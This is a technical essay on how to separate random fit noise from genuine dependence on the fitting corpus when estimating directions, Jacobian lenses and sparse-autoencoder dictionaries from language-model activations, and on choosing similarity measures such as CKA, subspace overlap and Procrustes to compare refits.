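# Separating fit noise from corpus dependence in the geometry of model activations

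## What is estimated, and why two fits differ

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries for every token at every layer. To understand what happens inside a model, researchers often treat these vectors as points in a high-dimensional space and describe the shapes they make, such as a direction that separates true statements from false ones, a subspace that carries information about a topic, a cluster of related words, or an angle between the vectors for two concepts. Because researchers usually can't read these shapes directly from the model's weights, they run text through the model, collect the vectors and fit a shape to them. The shape they report is therefore a statistical estimate.

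A paper might claim that animal words form a cluster at some layer. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses similar wording when it prompts a language model to label groups of tokens that "cluster together in the model's activation space at this layer". This description specifies a model and a layer but not the text used to collect the activations.

Suppose a researcher found the animal cluster by running 1,000 Wikipedia articles through the model, and now repeats the fit. With the same articles and a new random seed, a few words at the edge of the cluster may drop out. With 1,000 other Wikipedia articles, a few different words may drop out. With 1,000 pages of software documentation, "python" may leave the cluster, because the model computes different numbers for that word in a sentence about installing packages. This last change shows that the cluster depends on the text, while the first two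 show only how precisely the researcher measured it. A single second fit on the software pages would combine all three effects into one observed difference.

### Activations, recipes and refits

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Many geometric estimates use activations from the residual stream. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, this is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe how this vector encodes little more than the current token at the first layer and directly determines the next-token prediction by the last. The layers in between add information from the surrounding text, so the same word has different activations in different sentences.

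A geometric estimate is any direction, subspace, set of vectors, distance matrix or summary number computed from a model's internals on some text. The recipe is the layer, method, sample size, token filters, hyperparameters and anything else about the fit that is fixed in advance, except the text and the random seed. The fitting corpus, or just "corpus" below, is the text source from which the documents come. A refit repeats the recipe with a new seed, new documents from the same corpus, or both.

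*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits a Jacobian lens (defined below) using layers 8 to 32 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and 24 generic chain-of-thought texts, each longer than 200 characters and cut to 128 tokens. Another group could follow this recipe with 24 other texts of the same sort, but to repeat the original fit exactly they would also need the list of the original 24. *JLD* (2026), which fits a related lens to an image encoder, accordingly advises users to save the corpus manifest and random seed with the result.

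A comparison between corpora can't isolate the effect of the text if the fitting settings also change. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two learned dictionaries of directions for one small model, Pythia-70m. One was fitted on the RedPajama dataset and the other on the Pile, another large text collection. The RedPajama fit used 100 million tokens, a context length of 256 and 32 active entries per token, while the Pile fit used 8.2 billion tokens, a context length of 2,049 and 16 active entries per token. Any of these differences could account for the dissimilarities between the dictionaries. The paper also compares fits on RedPajama and OpenWebText with 100 million tokens each, which comes much closer to changing only the corpus.

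### The fitting corpus is not the training data

A model learns its weights from its training data. The fitting corpus is the text that researchers later run through the trained model to produce activations, without changing its weights. The same text can serve both purposes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted dictionaries to Pythia 160M on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the corpus Pythia was trained on. Gurnee and colleagues used fitting text from a distribution similar to pretraining data.

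If an estimate fitted on Wikipedia differs from one fitted on program code, then the same model produces different activations on the two kinds of text, or carries them forward differently. This difference does not show how the model would have turned out if it had been trained only on code.

Answering that would require retraining the model, which introduces its own variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports statistics that subtract one independently trained model from another. A bootstrap over its test probes (recomputing the statistic on many resamples of them) holds both models fixed, so the interval doesn't include variation between training runs. The paper therefore adds a separate term for variance across training seeds. From here on, the model's weights are fixed and only the fit is repeated.

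### Three fitted objects

The simplest direction is a difference of means. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines it for a set $D_+$ of prompts that show some concept and a set $D_-$ of prompts that do not:

$$\mathbf{u}=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-}\mathbf{a}(p),$$

where $\mathbf{a}(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$. When matched counterexamples are hard to find, a common substitute for $D_-$ is the full dataset, which turns the second average into a general mean. Once the prompts are fixed the arithmetic has one answer, and no seed enters.

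The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues is an average too, but an average of matrices. Suppose somebody nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small nudge the relation is linear, and the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, describes it. A Jacobian from one prompt reflects that prompt's peculiarities, so the lens averages over positions and prompts:

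$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fit produces one square matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. The default recipe uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. To read an activation $h_\ell$, one computes $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$, where $W_U$ is the model's unembedding matrix, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for each vocabulary token. The top-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction tied to one token, and geometric claims are about these directions.

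The published pseudocode sums over target positions $t'$ and averages over source positions $t$, while the formula averages over both. If every sequence has $T$ tokens and the expectation weights all pairs $(t,t')$ equally, the two versions differ only by the factor $(T+1)/2$ (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the normalisation step removes. If sequences vary in length, the factor changes from prompt to prompt and long prompts count for more, which is why the recipe includes sequence length.

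The average Jacobian over many contexts can also look unlike the Jacobian of any one context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) splits the lens into a part that all contexts share and the average of a context-specific remainder. When the remainders point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and the shared part dominates. They cancel less when different contexts' responses to the same small perturbation overlap more, as one would expect in a narrow corpus of similar documents. The corpus can therefore affect the lens through the amount of cancellation as well as through the individual Jacobians.

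Computing a lens exactly takes one backward pass through the model per output dimension and involves no random seed. Some implementations save time by using random probes, which makes the estimate vary with the seed. For example, *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made lens files on Hugging Face, lists 32 projections for a model whose activations have 3,584 entries.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the common TopK version the objective is

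$$\min_{E,D,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i-b-Dz_i\rVert^2,\qquad z_i=\text{TopK}\big(E(h_i-b)\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions. Training starts from random weights, and the objective has many local optima. Even when two runs saw identical data in identical order, Paulo and Belrose could match only 42% of the entries between them.

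### The four terms

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply the estimation view to circuits, the sub-networks that researchers hold responsible for particular behaviours. Their target is the expected importance score of a component over a whole distribution of inputs, and a finite dataset supplies only an approximation to it. They study resampling of the data separately from shifts in the distribution and from changes of method. For a geometric estimate the same separation can take this form:

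$$\hat\theta_{c,s,r}=\mu+\kappa_c+\delta_{c,s}+\varepsilon_{c,s,r}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_{c,s,r}$ is the estimate from corpus $c$, document sample $s$ and seed $r$, and $\theta_c$ is the average over infinitely many refits on corpus $c$, each with new documents and a new seed. The common value $\mu$ is the average of $\theta_c$ over the corpora under study, and the corpus effect $\kappa_c$ is $\theta_c-\mu$. Sampling noise $\delta_{c,s}$ is the average over seeds on sample $s$, minus $\theta_c$. Seed noise $\varepsilon_{c,s,r}$ is the remainder. Fit noise is the sum of sampling noise and seed noise. The four terms add up to the estimate by construction, so the equation holds without any assumptions about the model.

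Suppose the estimate is a score for how tightly the animal words cluster, and refits average 0.30 on Wikipedia and 0.20 on fiction. With those two corpora, the common value is 0.25 and the corpus effects are +0.05 and −0.05. One Wikipedia fit might score 0.31 because its sample of articles raised the score by 0.02 and its seed lowered it by 0.01. The difference between that fit and a fiction fit combines the corpus dependence of 0.10 with the noise from both fits, and we can't separate the two from those scores alone.

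The equation applies only to quantities that can be subtracted, such as scores and lens matrices. The entries of an SAE have no natural order, and an eigenvector may flip its sign between fits, so for these objects the decomposition applies to a suitable summary of the object or to the object after alignment.

$\theta_c$ also belongs to a recipe with a stated sample size, which matters because sample size can affect the result. The squared length of a difference-of-means vector, for example, is too large on average by exactly the variance of the vector, which is greater in small samples. A researcher who compares 50 prompts from one corpus with 5,000 from another could therefore find a difference in length that has nothing to do with either corpus.

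### Exposing each term

| Term | What to change | What to hold fixed | Effect of more text from the same corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed noise | The seed | Recipe and documents | Absent from a difference of means or an exact lens; may persist in an SAE |
| Sampling noise | The documents | Recipe and corpus; average over seeds if there are any | Shrinks |
| Corpus effect | The corpus | Recipe, including sample size; average over refits | Stays, and becomes easier to see |
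| Common value | Nothing: average over several corpora | Recipe and the list of corpora | Stays |

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, for a fixed set of concept examples, the variance of a difference-of-means vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random comparison samples. If a refit also redraws the $n$ concept examples, and all draws are independent, the total variance is $\text{tr}(\Sigma_x)/n+\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)/N$, where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_z$ are the covariances of the concept and comparison groups. Adding comparison samples doesn't reduce the first term.

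Some summaries can be estimated from little text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a lens on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. A single prompt was enough to show the broad division between early and late layers, but the finer pattern took about 100 prompts.

The corpus effect behaves differently. In the clearest case, *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese web text and applied them to identical activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked the Chinese word for London first. For Ministral-3-8B, the paper fitted lenses on two disjoint sets of 100 texts per language, which allows a comparison between same-language and cross-language disagreement that a single pair of fits does not. Lenses from the same language disagreed on the top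 token for 1–10% of 80 evaluation prompts, depending on the layer, while lenses from different languages disagreed for 64–100%, a gap too large to be explained by resampling within a language.

More text did not close the gap either. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 80%, 66%, 51% and 62% of prompts at four layers when each was fitted on 100 texts, and on 79%, 61%, 54% and 64% when each was fitted on 300. Qwen had only one fit per language at each size, so its fit noise is unknown, but disagreement from sampling noise alone should have fallen with three times the text. In the same experiments, the Jacobian lens and a lens fitted by ridge regression disagreed on 49–92% of prompts, even though both used the same English corpus.

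The word "seed" can refer to different sources of variation. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), the seed selects the sentences, so repeated builds with different seeds show sampling noise. Two models compared at the same seed share their sentences and therefore part of their noise, which inflated their agreement by a measured 0.035 for one pair of models. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) lists SAEs for one layer of GPT2-small on five text sources with two seeds each, so the corpus varies while the model stays fixed. Comparing the two seeds within a source shows seed noise, but it shows sampling noise only if the second run also draws new documents.

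### Where one corpus ends

Sampling noise and the corpus effect both come from changing the text. Only the definition of the corpus separates them.

The choice may be one file, one website, or web text in general. Suppose a fit averages over $n$ pages from each of $m$ websites. If the corpus is web text in general, and the sites are a random draw from it, the variance from sampling is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{site}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{page}}}{mn}.$$

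Sampling ten thousand pages from one site makes the noise from differences between its pages tiny, but does not reduce the noise from differences between sites. A researcher who refits on fresh pages from that site will see very little variation, because the refits measure only the site's sampling noise. This is the right estimate of fit noise if the corpus is the site, in which case differences between sites are corpus effects. If the corpus is the web, the estimate is far too small because it leaves out the differences between sites.

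In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied scores for how well a written explanation of an SAE entry predicts when the entry is active. These scores are not geometric estimates, but the study's design has separate terms for corpus and random draw. The researchers accept that an entry may score differently on Wikipedia than on the Pile because it is specialised. They regard the Pile and C4 as two collections of general web text, so they attribute the instability between them to sampling noise. Someone who had defined each dataset as its own corpus would have attributed the same instability to a corpus effect, at least provisionally. On one of the scores, the ten best entries on the Pile and on C4 overlapped at 0.68 times the rate expected by chance. But two draws from a single corpus also overlapped at near or below chance on that score, so the mismatch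 between the datasets is not evidence of a corpus effect under either definition.

The corpus boundary affects the target of the estimate as well as the noise. For an exact lens on texts of equal length, the settled value for a corpus that is half English and half Chinese is the midpoint of the English and Chinese lenses, a matrix that may describe neither language well. The boundary also determines what counts as a held-out corpus, which is a text source that played no part in fitting the estimate or choosing the recipe. C4 is held out from a fit on the Pile if each dataset is its own corpus, but not if the corpus is general web text, since both datasets then belong to it.

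Either definition can be defended, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can dismiss an awkward difference as noise by widening the corpus, or present noise as a finding by narrowing it. The researcher therefore has to declare the definition before the fit, and should specify the source, the filters, and the unit that a refit draws afresh (a passage, a document or a whole site).

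## Choosing how to compare two fits

Measuring fit noise or corpus dependence requires a number for how far apart two fits are, and different measures can give opposite answers for the same pair. Suppose a researcher fits a direction for each of 20 animal words on Wikipedia, repeats the fit on fiction, and reports that "the structure survived". This could mean that each word kept its direction, that the 20 directions still span the same subspace, that the distances between the words stayed the same, or that both fits give the same readout for any given activation. If the vectors are identical, the other three follow, but the subspace or the distances can stay the same even when the vectors change. For example, the words could trade directions within the same subspace, or the whole arrangement could rotate without changing any distance.

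### The same vectors

If the vectors have labels, as in a lens with one vector per token, the simplest measure is the average cosine between the two vectors for each label. The entries of a sparse autoencoder have no labels, so a researcher has to pair them first. The usual approach picks the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

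where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the $m$ vectors from each fit. Matching makes their order irrelevant, and it also slightly raises the score of unrelated vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.016$ in size, but the best of 32,768 random candidates reaches about 0.065.

Real vectors can score much higher than this without having anything specific in common, because they often share a large average. For example, if every vector is the sum of one common vector and an individual part of the same length, and all these parts are at right angles to each other, any two vectors have a cosine of 0.5. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares Jacobian lenses across models and subtracts the average vector before computing cosines. Shuffling the labels of one fit and recomputing the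 score shows how much similarity remains by chance.

Researchers often take the absolute value of the cosine because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. For a difference of means, the sign shows which group of prompts the direction points toward. If a truth direction fitted on news pointed exactly opposite to one fitted on fiction, the absolute cosine would be 1 even though the two fits contradict each other. The sign also matters for SAE entries, because an SAE only adds their directions to the reconstruction.

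Cosines also don't depend on vector length, so they can miss a difference in the readout. An activation might score 3.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog". If a second fit only doubles the length of the "dog" vector, "dog" scores 5.0 and becomes the top token, although the cosine between each token's vectors in the two fits is still 1.

### The same subspace

Let $U$ and $W$ be matrices whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each fit's subspace. The singular values of $U^\top W$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle repeats the search at right angles to the directions already found. Subspace overlap is the average squared cosine:

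$$\text{overlap}(U,W)=\frac{1}{k}\lVert U^\top W\rVert_F^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The squared entries of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1, so each has an expected value of $1/d$, and a $k$-dimensional subspace captures $k/d$ of the squared length on average. This is the chance level of overlap, and for $k=20$ and $d=4{,}096$ it is $20/4{,}096\approx 0.0049$. Because this level is so low, two fits can exceed it while having little in common. If they share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, their overlap is $1/20=0.05$, about ten times the chance level, and the shared direction might be just the average activation.

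The overlap expected by chance is much higher when the subspace takes up a larger part of the space. *JLD* works with 64-dimensional subspaces of a 384-dimensional space, where chance overlap is $64/384$, or 0.167. Refits with fresh image crops and random probes had an overlap of 0.962. Lenses fitted to a single image overlapped the full lens by a median of 0.72. This is not good evidence that the subspace depends strongly on the image, because lenses fitted to the same image by two different methods overlapped by only 0.69.

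The average overlap can be the same whether every direction has changed slightly or a few have been lost completely. An overlap of 0.90 for $k=20$ could mean that 18 directions match perfectly and two are lost, or that all 20 have tilted by about 18 degrees. If the claim concerns one of the lost directions, the two cases lead to opposite conclusions, so the principal angles should accompany the average.

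The choice of $k$ can also create disagreement. Suppose $k = 20$ and the 20th and 21st directions of a principal component analysis explain almost the same variance. Which one enters the subspace then depends on noise, and a swap lowers the overlap by 0.05 even when the variances have barely changed. The share of one fit's variance that the other fit's subspace captures is a useful check, since it changes little when two directions with nearly equal variance are swapped.

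Subspace overlap doesn't change when vectors are reordered, rescaled, flipped in sign or rotated within their subspace, so two learned dictionaries can have different entries even when their subspaces agree. It can't distinguish two fits when the vectors in each span the whole space. A lens has more vocabulary vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, and these vectors typically span the entire stream, in which case two complete lenses have an overlap of 1 regardless of the text used to fit them.

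### The same pairwise distances

Another approach is to compute the distance between every pair of words in each fit and correlate the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances, where $n$ is the number of words. Rotating all the vectors in a fit together doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't affect the correlation, and neither does rescaling them all by the same factor.

Adding a constant to every distance also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show that a cluster is equally tight in both fits. Suppose animal words lie 0.2 apart and 0.8 from non-animal words in one fit, but 0.4 apart and 0.7 from non-animal words in another. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly, since each distance in the second fit is half the corresponding distance in the first plus 0.3. But the cluster is much looser in the second fit, where non-animal words are only 1.75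 times as far from an animal word as other animal words are, compared with four times in the first.

Each word appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the standard significance test for a correlation doesn't apply. A suitable alternative is to shuffle the word labels of one fit many times and recompute the correlation each time, which gives the distribution expected by chance. Murphy and Brostow use this kind of test, though they correlate cosine similarities instead of distances. In one comparison between a vision encoder and language models on 27 object classes, the correlation was 0.07, while 1% of shuffles gave 0.12 or more.

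A more local measure is the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both fits. With 1,456 words, random rankings would give an average share of $\kappa=10/1{,}455\approx0.7\%$. Subtracting $\kappa$ from the observed share and dividing by $1-\kappa$ gives a score that is 0 at chance level and 1 when the neighbours are identical. The score can stay high when distant clusters move relative to one another, so it suits claims about related words better than claims about overall layout.

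### The upward bias of CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares full matrices of pairwise similarities. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold one fitted vector per row, after subtracting the average vector of each fit, and let $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ hold the inner products between all rows. Then

$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{tr}(KL)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}.$$

The score is 1 when the similarity matrices are proportional, but it isn't 0 when the fits are unrelated. Each diagonal entry compares an item with itself, and these entries are large and positive in both matrices whatever the fits have in common. For $n$ random vectors with no preferred direction in $d$ dimensions, the expected score is approximately

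$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated fits score about 0.80 with 1,000 words and about 0.04 with 100,000 words. Real vectors vary mainly along fewer directions, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Using different numbers of words in the two comparisons can easily conceal a corpus effect. A researcher might compare two Wikipedia fits on 10,000 words, but compare a Wikipedia fit with a software fit on only the 500 words that both corpora share. For random vectors, the expected scores are 0.29 in the first comparison and 0.89 in the second, so fits from different corpora could appear more similar than two fits from the same corpus.

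Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the subtraction of averages. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the similarity matrices with zero diagonals, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, then

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right],$$

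and debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. Its value for unrelated fits is close to 0 and can be slightly negative. Murphy and Brostow use it on 1,456 words, where shuffling the labels gives 0.002. Debiasing doesn't undo the loss of agreement that fit noise causes, which needs a separate correction.

A shuffled baseline can also be too low. Every lens vector is a row of the unembedding matrix multiplied by the Jacobian. When Murphy and Brostow gave the transformer blocks of ten models random weights but kept their trained output layers, lenses from different model families still had a debiased CKA of 0.57, compared with 0.78 for fully trained models. The random blocks pass activations through almost unchanged, so the lens vectors are close to the rows of the unembedding matrix, which are arranged similarly in different models.

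Two lenses fitted to one model share the same unembedding matrix, which should make them agree even more. A better baseline is each lens's agreement with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate activations and involves no fitting. If a model's English and Chinese lenses scored 0.90 against each other and each scored 0.90 against the logit lens, their agreement with each other would be weak evidence that the two corpora had produced the same Jacobian.

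CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions with the largest variance, because it depends on squared variances. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. The large direction accounts for about half the total variance but contributes 10,000 of the 10,099 in squared variance. With many items, two fits that share only this direction would score about 0.99, with or without debiasing.

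### Why a free rotation is usually too lenient

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one set of vectors closest to another:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F=PQ^\top,\qquad\text{where } X^\top Y=P\Sigma Q^\top$$

is a singular value decomposition. If $X$ and $Y$ each have a total squared length of 1, the sum of the singular values in $\Sigma$ is a similarity score, which equals 1 when a rotation gives an exact match.

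The table below shows how altering one of two matching fits affects each measure. "Relabel" means assigning the same vectors to different words.

| Measure | Reverse one vector | Relabel | Rotate all vectors | Rescale all vectors | Value for unrelated fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, given labels | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | About 0 after subtracting averages |
| Cosine after matching | Changes | Same | Changes | Same | Slightly above 0 |
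| Subspace overlap | Same | Same | Changes, unless the rotation stays inside the subspace | Same | $k/d$ |
| Distance correlation | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | About 0 |
| Debiased CKA | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | About 0 |
| Procrustes similarity | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | Can be close to 1 |

Procrustes similarity has a high chance level because a rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ adjustable parameters, about 8.4 million for $d=4{,}096$. A rotation can align two unrelated sets of 20 random directions with a similarity above 0.99, because the directions within each set are almost perpendicular. Chance similarity falls as the number of vectors grows, but when Murphy and Brostow aligned lenses of different language models, shuffled word pairs still scored 0.40, compared with 0.77 for correct pairs. They also tested rotations on words left out of the fit, which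 is a much safer way to use Procrustes.

Comparing two separately trained models requires something like a rotation to align their activations, because their coordinates have no common meaning. Rotating all the activations of a typical transformer and adjusting its weights to compensate would not change any output. Two fits to one model do share coordinates, because the same weights read the residual stream for both, so a direction that has turned by 90 degrees picks out different information. If the same rotation turned every fitted vector by 90 degrees, distance correlations, CKA and Procrustes similarity would all be perfect, even though each vector would have a different effect on the model.

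Comparisons between refits should therefore normally use the vectors' original coordinates. Rotating within a fitted subspace is reasonable if the method determines only the subspace, leaving the axes arbitrary. A free rotation is reasonable if the claim is only about shape, such as whether the days of the week form a circle. It also helps to report the score before and after rotation, because a large gain on held-out words would show that the arrangement had rotated as a whole instead of losing its shape.

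### Splitting coordinates instead of documents

Some stability scores need only one fit. One method randomly splits the coordinates of every vector into two halves, calculates a distance matrix from each half, and correlates the matrices. A high score means the same pairwise geometry appears in both halves.

The split-half score depends on the choice of axes. Suppose each word has the coordinates $(a+e,\;a-e)$, where $a$ varies widely between words and $e$ is a small, unrelated amount. Either coordinate alone gives nearly the same distances, so the score is close to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the coordinates into $(\sqrt2\,a,\;\sqrt2\,e)$, up to sign. One half now contains only $a$ and the other only $e$, so the score falls to about 0. The rotation doesn't change the distances computed from both coordinates, and CKA between the two versions is exactly 1.

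A low correlation between this score and CKA across many encoders would be consistent with the two measuring different properties, but it wouldn't show whether refits agree. It could also come from pooling encoders where the relationship is positive with others where it is negative. An exact lens refitted on identical documents returns the same matrix whether its split-half score is high or low. A Wikipedia fit and a software fit could also each score close to 1 while pointing in different directions. To measure sampling noise, the researcher has to split the documents, fit each half separately, and compare the results.

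### The same readout

One can also compare two fits by their outputs on the same activations. For lenses, two common measures are the share of activations on which both give the same top token and the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two lenses' probability distributions over tokens, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical.

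*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that two lenses can have similar vectors but different readouts. It compares the logit lens with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map and a constant vector to predict the model's output. In roughly the first third of the layers, corresponding vectors had a cosine of about 0.9, but the lenses almost never gave the same top token. The difference came almost entirely from the tuned lens's constant, which the cosine leaves out, and removing the constant brought the divergence close to zero. The Jacobian and logit lenses also disagreed in somewhat later layers, where their average cosine rose to around 0.7 while top-token agreement stayed low. These comparisons are between methods rather than refits, but they show that readouts need to be checked even when the cosine is high.

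Two lenses can agree on the top token by chance. If each independently ranks a newline first on 30% of activations, they agree on newlines 9% of the time. The total chance agreement is the sum, over all tokens, of the product of the two lenses' frequencies. Top-token agreement can also be too strict a measure for some claims. He and colleagues' English and Chinese lenses gave the word for London in different languages, so the tokens differed but arguably referred to the same city. A researcher interested in concepts could count translations as equivalent, provided that the recipe specifies this in advance.

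### The distance between J-spaces

Gurnee and colleagues define a way to compare whole lenses that depends neither on matching individual vectors nor on the subspace they span. They describe the J-space of a lens as the set of points that one can build by adding together nonnegative multiples of a few of its vectors, typically about 25. For a lens with J-space $\mathcal F$, the distance from an activation $x$ to the nearest such point is

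$$d_{\mathcal F}(x)=\min_{|S|=k}\lVert x-\Pi_S x\rVert,$$

where $S$ is a choice of $k$ lens vectors and $\Pi_S$ projects $x$ onto their span. The distance between two J-spaces is the root-mean-square difference between these errors over a distribution $\mu$ of activations:

$$\Delta_\mu(\mathcal F,\mathcal G)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\big[g(x)^2\big]},\qquad\text{where } g(x)=d_{\mathcal F}(x)-d_{\mathcal G}(x).$$

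A one-sided version counts only the activations that $\mathcal G$ approximates worse than $\mathcal F$ does. It is useful for checking whether one J-space approximately contains another, because if it is zero, $\mathcal G$ does at least as well as $\mathcal F$ on all the activations tested.

The formula doesn't quite match the verbal definition, because a span allows negative multiples. If a lens vector is $v$, the activation $-v$ has zero error under the formula, but it may lie far from every nonnegative combination. This matters if two fits differ in sign, so a recipe should specify which version it uses. Finding the exact minimum would also require searching every set of 25 vectors in the vocabulary, which is infeasible. The paper suggests orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one vector at a time. This approximation adds some error.

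The distance $\Delta_\mu$ does not depend on how the vectors are labelled. If a second fit swapped the vectors for "London" and "Paris", the J-space would be the same set of points and $\Delta_\mu$ would be zero, but the lens would output the wrong city. Two J-spaces can also approximate an activation equally well with very different points. For example, in a plane, let $\mathcal F$ be the horizontal axis and $\mathcal G$ the vertical axis. The activation $(1,1)$ is at distance 1 from both, so the difference is zero, even though the nearest points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are orthogonal. For the activation $(3,1)$, the distances are 1 and 3, so the difference is 2.

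The same two fits would therefore have a distance of 0 on a corpus whose activations were all at $(1,1)$ and a distance of 2 on one whose activations were all at $(3,1)$. The distance depends on the evaluation corpus even after fitting is over. If a researcher compared Wikipedia refits on Wikipedia activations and software refits on software activations, a difference between the two distances could come from the evaluation text rather than the fits.

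The remedy is to choose one evaluation set before fitting and use it for every pair of fits. It should contain equal amounts of text from each corpus under study, and none of the documents used in any fit. Its documents are new to the fits but come from the same sources, so it is not a held-out corpus. The model does not change between fits, so the researcher needs to compute its activations on this text only once. Measures that compare fitted vectors directly, such as CKA over words, likewise need one word list for every pair. The researcher should also report the score separately for each corpus, since two lenses might agree on Wikipedia activations and differ on software activations, and the pooled score would show only moderate disagreement.

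## Refitting estimates that are averages over text

After choosing a measure, a researcher needs to find out how large a difference fit noise alone produces. This is easiest for estimates that are averages over documents, such as a difference of means, a covariance matrix or an exact Jacobian lens. For these, the researcher can use simple arithmetic to calculate the error of a fit on all the text from the error of a fit on half of it, without collecting more documents.

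### Comparing two halves

The researcher shuffles the $n$ documents, divides them into two disjoint halves, runs the recipe on each and measures the distance between the results. Let $J^*$ be the value that the fit would settle on with unlimited text from the corpus. Each half gives this value plus an error:

$$J_A=J^*+E_A,\qquad J_B=J^*+E_B,\qquad J_A-J_B=E_A-E_B.$$

The unknown $J^*$ cancels, so the difference is pure noise.

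Suppose the documents are independent draws, and let $V$ be the average squared distance between one document's matrix and $J^*$. An average over $m$ documents has an expected squared error of $V/m$. Each half contains $n/2$ documents, so its squared error is $2V/n$ on average, and the squared distance between the halves is the sum of the two, $4V/n$. The full fit has a squared error of $V/n$. Taking square roots gives

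$$\text{error of the full fit}=\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}=\frac12\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert J_A-J_B\rVert_F^2}.$$

The error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as much text.

| Quantity | Expected square | Size if the halves are 10% apart |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the halves | $4V/n$ | 10% |
| Error of each half | $2V/n$ | 7.1% |
| Distance between two full-size fits on separate documents | $2V/n$ | 7.1% |
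| Error of the full fit | $V/n$ | 5% |

When a researcher compares a full-size Wikipedia fit with a full-size software fit, the relevant noise level is 7.1%, not the 10% measured between the halves. Software documents may also vary more than Wikipedia articles, so each corpus needs its own split.

The average of $\lVert J_A-J_B\rVert_F^2/4$ over every possible equal split is exactly $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the individual documents' matrices. A program can compute $s^2$ during the original fit by keeping a running total of the matrices' squared norms, so squared distances don't require separate fits. Measures such as top-token agreement and subspace overlap still require two.

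The text has to be split by the unit that the corpus definition specifies. If a refit would draw new websites, all the pages from one site belong in the same half, because otherwise the difference between the halves would understate the variation between sites. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a lens published on Hugging Face, used 1,000 web texts in four blocks of 250. Keeping the four matrices from such a fit allows six comparisons with almost no extra computation. The error of the full fit is the typical distance between two blocks' matrices divided by $\sqrt 8\approx2.8$. This assumes a shuffled file, since blocks from a file sorted by source would differ for reasons other than noise.

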